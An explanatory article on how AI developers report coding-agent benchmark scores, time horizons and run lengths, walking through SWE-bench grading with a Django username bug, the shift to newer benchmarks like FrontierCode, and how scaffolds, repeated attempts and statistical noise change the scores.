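# How AI Developers Report Coding-Agent Benchmark Scores and Claims About Long Autonomous Tasks

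## What developers measure when they test coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing files, running commands and checking the output, and repeats these steps until it submits a result. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models as coding agents before each release. They publish some of the results in a launch announcement, usually in a table of percentages that compares the new model with its predecessor and competitors. They give more detail in a system card, a document published at release that describes the model's tests and safety measures. Since 2025, announcements have also included claims about how long a model worked on its own, for instance more than 30 hours.

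### From a bug report to a benchmark task

Most of the tests imitate how programmers usually fix bugs. A software project keeps its files, and the history of every change to them, in a repository. Many projects make their repositories public on the website GitHub, including Django, a free toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. Someone noticed that Django accepted new usernames ending in an invisible line break, and wrote this up as an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. A programmer answers an issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Django checked each username against a pattern ending in `$`, which allows a final line break. The pull request replaced `$` with `\Z`, which does not. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, approved it.

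Programmers usually submit automated tests with such a change. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. For the username bug, a test can submit a name that ends in a line break and pass only if Django rejects it. Older tests in the repository check that ordinary names still work.

The username bug is now a task in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that OpenAI reviews in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An agent attempting the task receives the issue text and a copy of the repository from before the repair. It cannot see the gold patch (the human-written change that originally resolved the issue) or the hidden tests that determine whether its own change passes.

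A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a repository, it needs a scaffold (some developers write "harness"), the software that gives it tools, instructions and limits. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and ends the attempt when the model submits its work or reaches a limit. Every published score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, even when the announcement names only the model. A scaffold can be simple. The SWE-bench team's mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines of Python, reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025.

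### Scores, time horizons and run lengths

Three different quantities appear in announcements and in the commentary on them, and two of the three come in hours.

In the simplest case, a benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that an agent solves. The score is lower when the tasks are harder, and it contains no information about time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified, or 400 of its 500 tasks, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the model's launch. The same model scored 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of more difficult tasks in several programming languages.

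A time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, expresses an agent's ability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is not how long the agent itself works, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

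Run length is the clock time for which an agent keeps working, regardless of how much it gets done. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex tasks. Fortune (2025) compared this with seven hours for Claude Opus 4, released four months earlier, and called the difference a significant improvement.

Two of Anthropic's later results show why a longer run is not in itself better. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) described how Claude had spent 11 days, largely without human help, rewriting the theorem's proof in a language that a computer can check. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had done the job in 30 hours. A ranking by run length would put the slower performance first. Clock time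 also shrinks when an agent divides its work among helpers, and the model can direct more than a thousand of them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so even two runs on the same task may be hard to compare.

Developers sometimes report these quantities so close together that a reader will confuse them. The launch post for Sonnet 4.5 says that the model leads on SWE-bench Verified, and the next sentence, which begins "Practically speaking", gives the 30-hour figure. The benchmark did not test work on that scale, though a reader could easily conclude that it had. When OpenAI built the benchmark, it asked software developers to estimate how long each task would take a person. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that, by these estimates, 196 of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

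### A short history of the benchmarks

Early coding tests such as HumanEval mostly set self-contained puzzles that a few lines of code could solve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was designed to be closer to a programmer's job. Its 2,294 tasks come from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories, filtered to those that resolved an issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The repositories averaged 438,000 lines of code, and the original fixes averaged about 33 lines.

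The best model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant to the issue, and the model wrote its change from those files. Unlike today's agents, it did not explore the repository or run any code. Even when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human programmers had edited, it solved only 4.8%. Scores have risen since then both because models are better and because they now work as agents that can look around, try a change and correct it.

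By August 2024, the best agents had scored 20% on the full SWE-bench. OpenAI had found that some tasks were nearly impossible because the issue omitted something the hidden tests required. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, then worked with the SWE-bench team to release 500 that passed review, calling the set SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, solved 33.2% of these with the best scaffold OpenAI tried, about twice its score on the original set.

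Developers came to quote their SWE-bench Verified scores at almost every launch. The benchmark was small enough to run often, people had checked its tasks, and its single percentage made it possible to compare models across companies. The top scores then converged. Steel.dev's public leaderboard, which consists largely of results that developers reported themselves, lists eight models from seven companies between 79.0% and 80.6%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning it is so easy that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

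On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had helped create and asked other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had concluded from an audit that faulty tests caused many of the remaining failures and that some of the solutions had appeared in models' training data. It recommended SWE-bench Pro for the time being.

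That recommendation did not last long. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. The leading models had scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI stopped using it. Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from the coding company Cognition. Cognition's October 2026 announcement of version 2.0 says the benchmark aims to judge whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change, which is a stricter standard than passing tests.

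By September, OpenAI's launch table no longer included any form of SWE-bench. For coding, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (where an agent works through a command line), DeepSWE, FrontierCode, a private set of database migrations, and a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, lists two coding scores, 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2.

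This turnover keeps the tests difficult but makes progress harder to track over time. Scores on SWE-benchVerified rose from 33% to 81% over a year and a half, and anyone could follow the change. FrontierCode has already changed between versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of version 1.1 and 42.8% on version 2.0, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 50.9% to 32.4%, though neither model had become worse. A score from late 2026 is meaningful only when compared with other scores on the same version of the same test, and few of those tests have more than a few months of results.

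### Who relies on the numbers

Announcements address customers more directly than any other audience. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) described the launch as an attempt to win back customers who had gone elsewhere for coding. Developers now often report price alongside the score. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as coming within half a point of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. Cost may matter more than the score to a company that pays for thousands of tasks a day.

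Large customers also run their own tests. The trading firm Jane Street found GPT-6 Astra the best model so far on its internal coding benchmarks, and a customer quoted at the launch of Sonnet 4.5 said its error rate on an internal code-editing test had fallen from 9% to zero. Such tests are probably closer to the buyer's real work than any public benchmark, but outsiders cannot repeat them, and the developer chooses which customers to quote. Investors also have a reason to follow benchmark scores, since a lead in coding can bring in business, but the scores don't show how much.

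Time horizons are more useful to forecasters than percentage scores. Percentages cannot rise above 100 and start over with each new benchmark, whereas hours of human work provide a single scale for comparing models from different years. METR fitted several curves to its results for models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fit much better than a straight line. Forecasters extend that curve to estimate when agents might handle tasks that take a person a week or a month. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

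Developers also use coding tests to help decide how dangerous a model might be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out rules for tracking hazardous abilities and matching them with safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk in a category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025, it revised the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category. Bug fixing is relevant to self-improvement because building an AI system is largely software work. A model that can do that work unaided could speed up the development of its successors, possibly beyond the pace at which people can test and correct them.

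When a developer uses a score to decide what safeguards a model needs, a score that is too low does as much harm as one that is too high. Customers waste money if they trust an inflated score, but a developer that underestimates its model may release it with weaker safeguards than its own rules require. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly out of this worry, because the original SWE-bench made models look less capable than they were. By the time OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, its scores were subject to errors in both directions. Faulty tests still rejected correct work, and models could pass tasks they might otherwise have failed by remembering solutions from training.

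## How an agent's code is graded

When an agent attempts a task from SWE-bench Verified, a grading program runs some of the project's own tests on the changed code and records a pass or a fail, without anyone reading the code. The Django username bug is a convenient example because the whole fix is two lines long.

### One task from start to finish

The benchmark lists the bug as `django__django-11099` and takes the task's text from the original bug report, Robert Grosse's *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django has two username checks, one that accepts only unaccented letters and one that accepts letters from any alphabet. Both compared the name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, where `^` marks the start of the name, `$` marks its end, and the middle part stands for one or more letters, digits, underscores or the symbols `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. Grosse traced the bug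 to the `$`, suggested replacing the whole pattern with `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, named the part of Django that needed the fix, and called the change trivial.

Each task specifies the version of the repository that the original programmer started from. Jimenez and colleagues copied the 12 repositories with their full history so that a setup program can return every file to that version. In the username task, both patterns still contain `$` when the agent starts. The agent also receives the title and text of Grosse's report, which contains the diagnosis and a working fix, so this bug requires less investigation than most.

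The agent now searches the files, edits the two patterns and perhaps runs a short script to see whether Django rejects a bad name. When it submits, the scaffold compares the edited files with the originals and saves the differences as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. The gold patch makes the same change in both checks:

```diff
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
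```

Grosse's bug report proposed `\A` where the gold patch keeps `^`. During the review, someone noticed that the new tests did not include a name that starts with a line break. The programmer working on the repair found that `^` already rejected such names and kept it. An agent that follows the bug report exactly and writes `\A` will therefore submit a different patch from the gold patch. It will still pass, because the two patterns behave identically here and the grading program never compares the patches.

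The grading program starts with a fresh copy of the old repository, applies the agent's patch, adds the test files from the original pull request and runs them. If the patch does not match the files, the attempt fails before any test runs. This happened often in 2023, when models had to write out the patch as text. The program could apply only 43% of Claude 2's patches. Agents that edit files directly rarely have this problem.

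The researchers sorted the tests into two groups by running the test files on the old code and again with the gold patch applied. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are the fail-to-pass tests, which show whether the agent has fixed the bug. Tests that passed both times are the pass-to-pass tests, which show whether the agent has broken something that used to work.

Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of the test file for this part of Django, contains one test for each username check. The test for unaccented letters checks that Django accepts "glenn" and "jean-marc" and rejects "o'connell", "jean marc" and a name that ends in a line break. The other test does the same with names like "René". Both tests fail under the old pattern because of the line break and pass under the new one. Without the acceptable names, an agent could pass by rejecting every username. Most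 of the file tests password rules, such as minimum length, which a correct repair leaves unchanged.

An attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes. An agent that corrected one username check but missed the other would get no credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that the official rule counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else, and an attempt that produces no valid patch equally as failures. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks that the agent completes successfully.

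A pass is weaker evidence than this strict rule may suggest. The program runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, and a large project has many others, so a change that fixed usernames but broke Django's handling of dates could pass. In the original SWE-bench, the typical task had 51 pass-to-pass tests, but about 60% of tasks had only one fail-to-pass test to show that the agent had fixed the bug.

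### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

The username task is fair because anyone who does what the bug report asks will pass. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair, and OpenAI reviewed a random sample of 1,699 tasks from that set to filter out the unfair ones.

Three software developers examined each task independently. They did not have to know the project, but they had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Each developer gave the task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how much the issue text left out and one for how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. A 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three developers' ratings, so a 2 or 3 from one developer was enough to remove a task.

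The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue text and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample, leaving about 540 tasks. It acknowledged that it had probably discarded some sound tasks, but accepted this in order to be more confident in the rest. The developers had no rating for the opposite problem, tests so lenient that they accept wrong code, and could only mention it in a comment field.

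OpenAI included as many as it could of the remaining tasks that would take a person more than an hour, then chose the rest of the benchmark at random. Even so, only 9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are this long, compared with about 22% in the original benchmark. The review had removed long tasks more often than short ones, perhaps because a larger change involves more details that the issue might omit and the tests might depend on.

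The final set was therefore easier as well as fairer, and either change could have contributed to the doubling of GPT-4o's score. OpenAI compared results among tasks of similar length, using several scaffolds, and found that success rates had risen within these groups too. The rise was clearest for shorter tasks, where OpenAI had the most data. Only swapping long tasks for short ones would not have changed the rates within each group, so at least part of the increase must have come from removing tasks that were close to impossible.

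OpenAI and the SWE-bench team also changed how the tests run. Some correct patches had failed because the grader's computer had the wrong software installed. The new grading program runs each task in a container, a sealed-off environment with fixed versions of the software the task needs.

### Grading in newer benchmarks

The benchmarks that developers have turned to since then differ in what they give the agent and in what they accept as success.

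| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | A repository and an expanded issue text | All hidden tests pass | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | An instruction and a computer to work on | The computer's final state passes all checks | 92.8% (SWE-2, September 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | As above, with harder tasks | As above | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
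| FrontierCode 2.0 | A repository, a short request and the project's guidelines | The change meets every requirement for merging, and its quality then sets the score | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

The Terminal-Bench scores come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which announced the company's own coding model. Models released since September may well have scored higher. Neither OpenAI's September launch table nor Anthropic's November one gives a newer SWE-bench Pro score.

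SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, uses the same grading rule as SWE-bench but different tasks. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the average solution is more than 100 lines long. Scale AI divided the tasks into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. Scale AI keeps a second set, from 12 other repositories, to itself. The third set comes from the private code of 18 start-ups, which is unlikely to be in models' training data.

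Scale AI also had people add a list of requirements to the issue texts and, where the tests need them, the names of new functions. An agent is then less likely to fail for choosing a different name, but it also has less to work out. When OpenAI recommended the benchmark, it was reporting results on the public set, where the risk of contamination is greatest. It found some contamination there, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

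Terminal-Bench, from researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, covers work beyond repairing a repository. The agent gets an instruction and a container with a command line, and might have to set up a server, recover a damaged file or train a small model. When it finishes, automated checks grade only the final state of the container, such as whether the server responds or the recovered file has the right contents, and not the steps the agent took.

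Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reproduces part of one task from version 4.0. The agent must write a much faster replacement for the code in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, that determines whether two networks have the same structure. The instruction describes the hidden checks. The new code must give the same answers as NetworkX on a range of cases, including empty networks and networks with points that link to themselves. It must also be at least 5,000 times faster, on average, on pairs of random networks with 300 points each. A correct program that is 4,900 times faster fails, and exceeding the target earns no extra credit.

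Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argues that this loss of detail explains much of the saturation in agent benchmarks. Hu reran Terminal-Bench tasks and found that models with the same pass/fail results differed more than tenfold on the underlying quantity. Hu proposes keeping the tasks but giving graded credit, on a scale where, for instance, each doubling of speed earns the same number of points, up to a limit. This suits tasks with a measurable result, but it would help little with the username bug, because Django either rejects the line break or doesn't.

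The usual remedy is a harder version of the benchmark, which can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. In Cognition's table, SWE-2 has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On version 4.0, SWE-2 scores 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9%. Anyone who had seen only the older results would have thought the two models were about equally good.

Cognition complains that tasks like the NetworkX one spell everything out, whereas people who use coding agents often give short, informal requests and expect the agent to infer the rest. FrontierCode tests whether agents can work from such requests. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The requests are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent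 also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, as a human contributor would.

For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some as blockers, which the change must meet to be merged. Hidden tests cover correct behaviour, as in SWE-bench. Other checks cover whether the agent edited files it had no reason to touch and whether its own tests are any good. The grading program checks the agent's tests by running them on the old code, where they should fail. For example, a new test for Django's username bug doesn't detect the bug if it passes with `$` still in the pattern.

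Language models do part of the grading. One reads the change and assesses qualities such as readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions. On some tasks, a model also adapts the hidden tests before they run so that an agent does not fail just for giving a function a different name, a common problem with fixed tests. A score can therefore depend on another model's judgement. To find weak grading criteria, Cognition has each task's author try to pass the task with a deliberately wrong solution, and then try to fail it with a correct one.

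A task from a C++ project shows how this differs from running tests alone. The agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. A user would see no difference, but the maintainer had made this a blocker because later changing where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text would split the message in two. The solution scored zero, though it would probably have passed a benchmark that checks only what the program prints.

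Version 2.0 of FrontierCode, released on October 27, 2026, has 43% more blockers and requires larger changes. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Grosse's report named both of Django's username checks, but a FrontierCode request might have named one and left the agent to find the other. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers had found small mistakes in the merged change.

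Cognition has an interest in the results because it sells a coding agent and trains its own models. It keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders cannot examine the criteria as they can with SWE-bench Verified. But there is no obvious sign that the benchmark favours Cognition, whose SWE-2 model scored 23.9% and came sixth of the eight models in the launch table for version 2.0.

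FrontierCode's main figure is an average of task scores, so it too is not a percentage of tasks solved, although launch tables list it beside such percentages. A solution gets zero if it fails any blocker. Otherwise it gets credit for each criterion it meets, weighted by importance, and can still fall well short of full marks. An agent that cleared the blockers on 60 of 100 tasks and earned 80% of the credit on each of those would score 48%. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% therefore means it produced changes fit to merge, by the maintainers' criteria, on at least 49.1% of the tasks and probably on more.

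## How test settings change the score

A model can earn different scores on the same tasks, under the same grading rule, depending on the test settings. Anthropic reported three scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified when it launched the model in 2025. The main score, 77.2%, was an average over ten runs with a limit of 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A version that could work with up to a million tokens at once scored 78.2%. The score rose to 82.0% when the model made several attempts at each task and Anthropic submitted the most promising one.

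The prompt can also change the score. For the 77.2% result, Anthropic added two sentences telling the model to use its tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write its own tests first. Anthropic did not report a score without them, so their effect is unknown. The lowest and highest scores differed by 4.8 percentage points, three times the range across eight leading models on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

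### Several attempts at one task

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a Django task. Their reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. One run went on to search a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. The runs diverged even though the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still produce small differences, which grow as the run goes on.

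Evaluators therefore distinguish pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. To estimate both for a task, they run the agent n times and count the c attempts that pass. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

- At least one of k succeeds: pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)
- All k succeed: C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Suppose an agent passes 6 of 10 attempts, so pass@1 is 60%. The ten attempts form 120 possible groups of three. Four of these groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or about 97%. Another 20 contain only successes, so the chance that all three attempts pass is 20/120, or about 17%.

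Cubing the 40% failure rate and subtracting the result from 1 is simpler and gives 93.6%, but this method's answers are too low on average because the 40% is itself an estimate from ten attempts. Counting groups avoids this error, so statisticians call it an unbiased estimator.

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, and it depends on how many attempts the agent gets and how many must succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each combination of two scaffolds and two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In one scaffold, Mistral's Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks per attempt on average (pass@1), 76.2% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 49.1% on all five. A programmer who can check the result and try again may care most about pass@5, but someone who leaves an agent to work unsupervised has more reason to care about consistency.

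### Choosing one attempt to submit

An agent cannot actually earn its pass@k score on a benchmark that accepts one answer per task. The pass@k calculation counts a task as solved if any attempt passes, but only the hidden tests reveal which attempt that was. A working system has to choose before it sees them. To get 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used this procedure:

1. The model makes several attempts at the task in parallel.
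2. The system runs the repository's existing, visible tests and discards any patch that breaks them.
3. A separate scoring model rates the remaining patches and picks the best.
4. The hidden tests grade that patch alone.

If an agent passes 60% of the time and makes three independent attempts, submitting one at random would pass 60% of the time, and always picking a passing attempt when there is one would pass about 94% of the time. Real selectors usually fall between the two, often far below the maximum. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), at least one of 26 attempts passed on 64.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A selector that ran newly written tests on the patches reached only 43.7%, and one that judged the attempts without running any code reached 42.8%. Both soon stopped improving as the number of attempts grew. Some of the new tests were faulty, passing wrong patches and failing correct ones.

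The quality of the selector can matter as much as the number of attempts. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three selectors using a model that scored 55.0% with one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts, two existing selectors reached about 59.5%, while a new one that predicts the test report without running the tests reached 68.2%.

Simple methods can also raise scores. In *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) made four attempts per task with OpenAI's gpt-oss models and chose the patch most similar to the other three. Measuring similarity by which parts of the model were active raised the average score from 44.9% to 48.2%. Comparing the text of the patches instead raised it to 48.0%.

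### How precise a score is

Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 tasks. Another 500 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of such differences, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks that an agent either passes or fails:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 76.5% to 83.5%. If two models with scores near 80% each attempted a different set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be about 2.5 points. The gap would have to be about 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

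A comparison of two models is more precise when both have attempted the same tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises both scores and leaves the gap between them much the same. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and calculating the standard error of those differences.

Comparing two agents task by task can reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 134 public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, including 18 that the other failed. Based on the 36 tasks where their results differed, the standard error is √36 / 500, or 1.2 percentage points. Treating the two results as unrelated would give 2.6 points.

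Even this precision is not enough to rank the leading agents. Liu and colleagues ran a task-by-task test on each of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top thirty and could not distinguish the two agents in any pair. Neighbours typically differed by a single task. The agents may still differ in ability, but 500 tasks are too few to put them in order.

Running the benchmark again reduces only part of the uncertainty. In Miller's analysis, the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) is

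(variance between tasks + variance between attempts / K) / n

where n is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts at each. The first term reflects how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. More attempts shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, because the agent is still working on the same tasks. In Miller's example, where those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a second attempt cuts the variance by a third and four attempts cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

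The mix of tasks can have a large effect on the score. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks unevenly from 12 repositories. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculated the scores with equal weight for each repository, and one submission's score moved by 12 points. This matters to buyers and forecasters because they want to know how an agent will do on work outside those 500 tasks.

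Repeated runs are still worthwhile, especially for comparing similar models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, task by task on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of tasks added only about a sixth as much noise as the randomness of the answers, so averaging over runs made the difference between the two versions much clearer. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten runs. They calculated that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

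Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get steadier results, because it can change what the test measures. Results for DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, support this advice. Its score in one scaffold fell from 31.4% at the recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero, and its results varied just as much from run to run.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent, their own minimal scaffold, but 34.9% in the more elaborate R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview did slightly better in R2E-Gym, the scaffold its developers had trained it in, than in nano-agent. A scaffold that suits one model may be a poor choice for another.

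Several other studies kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used 50 command-line tasks and kept the instructions to the model nearly identical. Two studies compared AI companies' own scaffolds with neutral ones that work with any company's models. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 private tasks, and *SWE-Serve* (2026) used 53 tasks on software that runs AI models, running each task three times.

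| Study | Model | Scores by scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | nano-agent 63.5%, R2E-Gym 34.9% |
| Dan and colleagues | Kimi K3 | OpenCode 97.7%, mini-SWE-agent 97.5%, Pi 96.0% |
| Dan and colleagues | Inkling | OpenCode 91.6%, mini-SWE-agent 89.9%, Pi 84.1% |
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | OpenCode 46%, OpenHands 46%, Goose 38% |
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | deepagents 50.0%, Anthropic's scaffold 48.8% |
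| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's scaffold 55.6%, deepagents 54.4% |
| *SWE-Serve* | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent 75.5%, Anthropic's scaffold 69.8% |
| *SWE-Serve* | GPT-5.6 Sol | mini-SWE-agent 75.5%, OpenAI's scaffold 73.6% |

For the leading companies' models, the differences between scaffolds are modest, and most could be due to chance. There is no sign that these models generally do better in their makers' scaffolds, even though companies design the two to work together. Small differences are expected on benchmarks that a model has nearly solved, such as SWE-Bench Pro V2, because a scaffold can't raise the score much further.

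Two scaffolds can give a model similar average scores but affect different kinds of tasks in opposite ways. In Arjmandi's study, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one on 61 repository tasks, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and recommends a new experiment to test it. The 80 tasks were also not a random sample, because Arjmandi had included every task on which the two companies' systems had different results in an earlier run.

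Some models remain very sensitive to the scaffold. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with three other scaffolds, using four models and 58 chains of coding tasks. No model did better in another scaffold than in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 did equally well in one of the other three, but GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in OpenAI's Codex, a scaffold mainly for OpenAI's own models. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke previously working features more often in all three than in mini-SWE-agent.

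Older models often gained a lot from a more elaborate scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in the fuller SWE-agent with extra tools, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects figures in which Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points when run in xAI's own scaffold. These comparisons combine results from different sources, so other settings may have differed too.

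In leaderboard data, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in. But three submissions using that model with one company's scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314, presumably because the company kept improving its software.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used 166 leaderboard runs to try to separate the model's effect on scores from the scaffold's. Most models had run in only one scaffold, which made the two effects impossible to tell apart, so Bulut also analysed the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular combination for 5%. With so few runs, the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the data are better,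 the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

The model usually affects the score more than the scaffold does. But leading models are usually only a few points apart, so a different scaffold can easily change which one comes first.

### Time, turns and reasoning effort

Evaluators differ in how they score unfinished attempts. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks, but 65 of those attempts passed. It scored 94.9%, and would have scored about 85% if running out of time had counted as failure.

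Arjmandi found the same thing with a 20-minute limit, where 22 of the 81 attempts that ran out of time had already produced a passing patch. An agent may have fixed the bug and still be running tests or tidying up when time runs out. But someone waiting for the agent to report that it had finished would have received nothing from those runs, so counting them as either passes or failures is defensible.

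Some evaluators instead limit the number of turns, where in each turn the model issues a command and reads the result. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised this limit from 25 to 150 without changing how much text the model could hold at once. Its best model benefited from the extra turns and reached 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

Many recent models also have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, with levels such as "high" and "max". Dan and colleagues report every score for a combination of model, effort level and scaffold because all three affect the result. In their main table, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% at "xhigh" effort and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% at "high". Because the models ran at different effort levels, even a larger gap would not have shown which was better.

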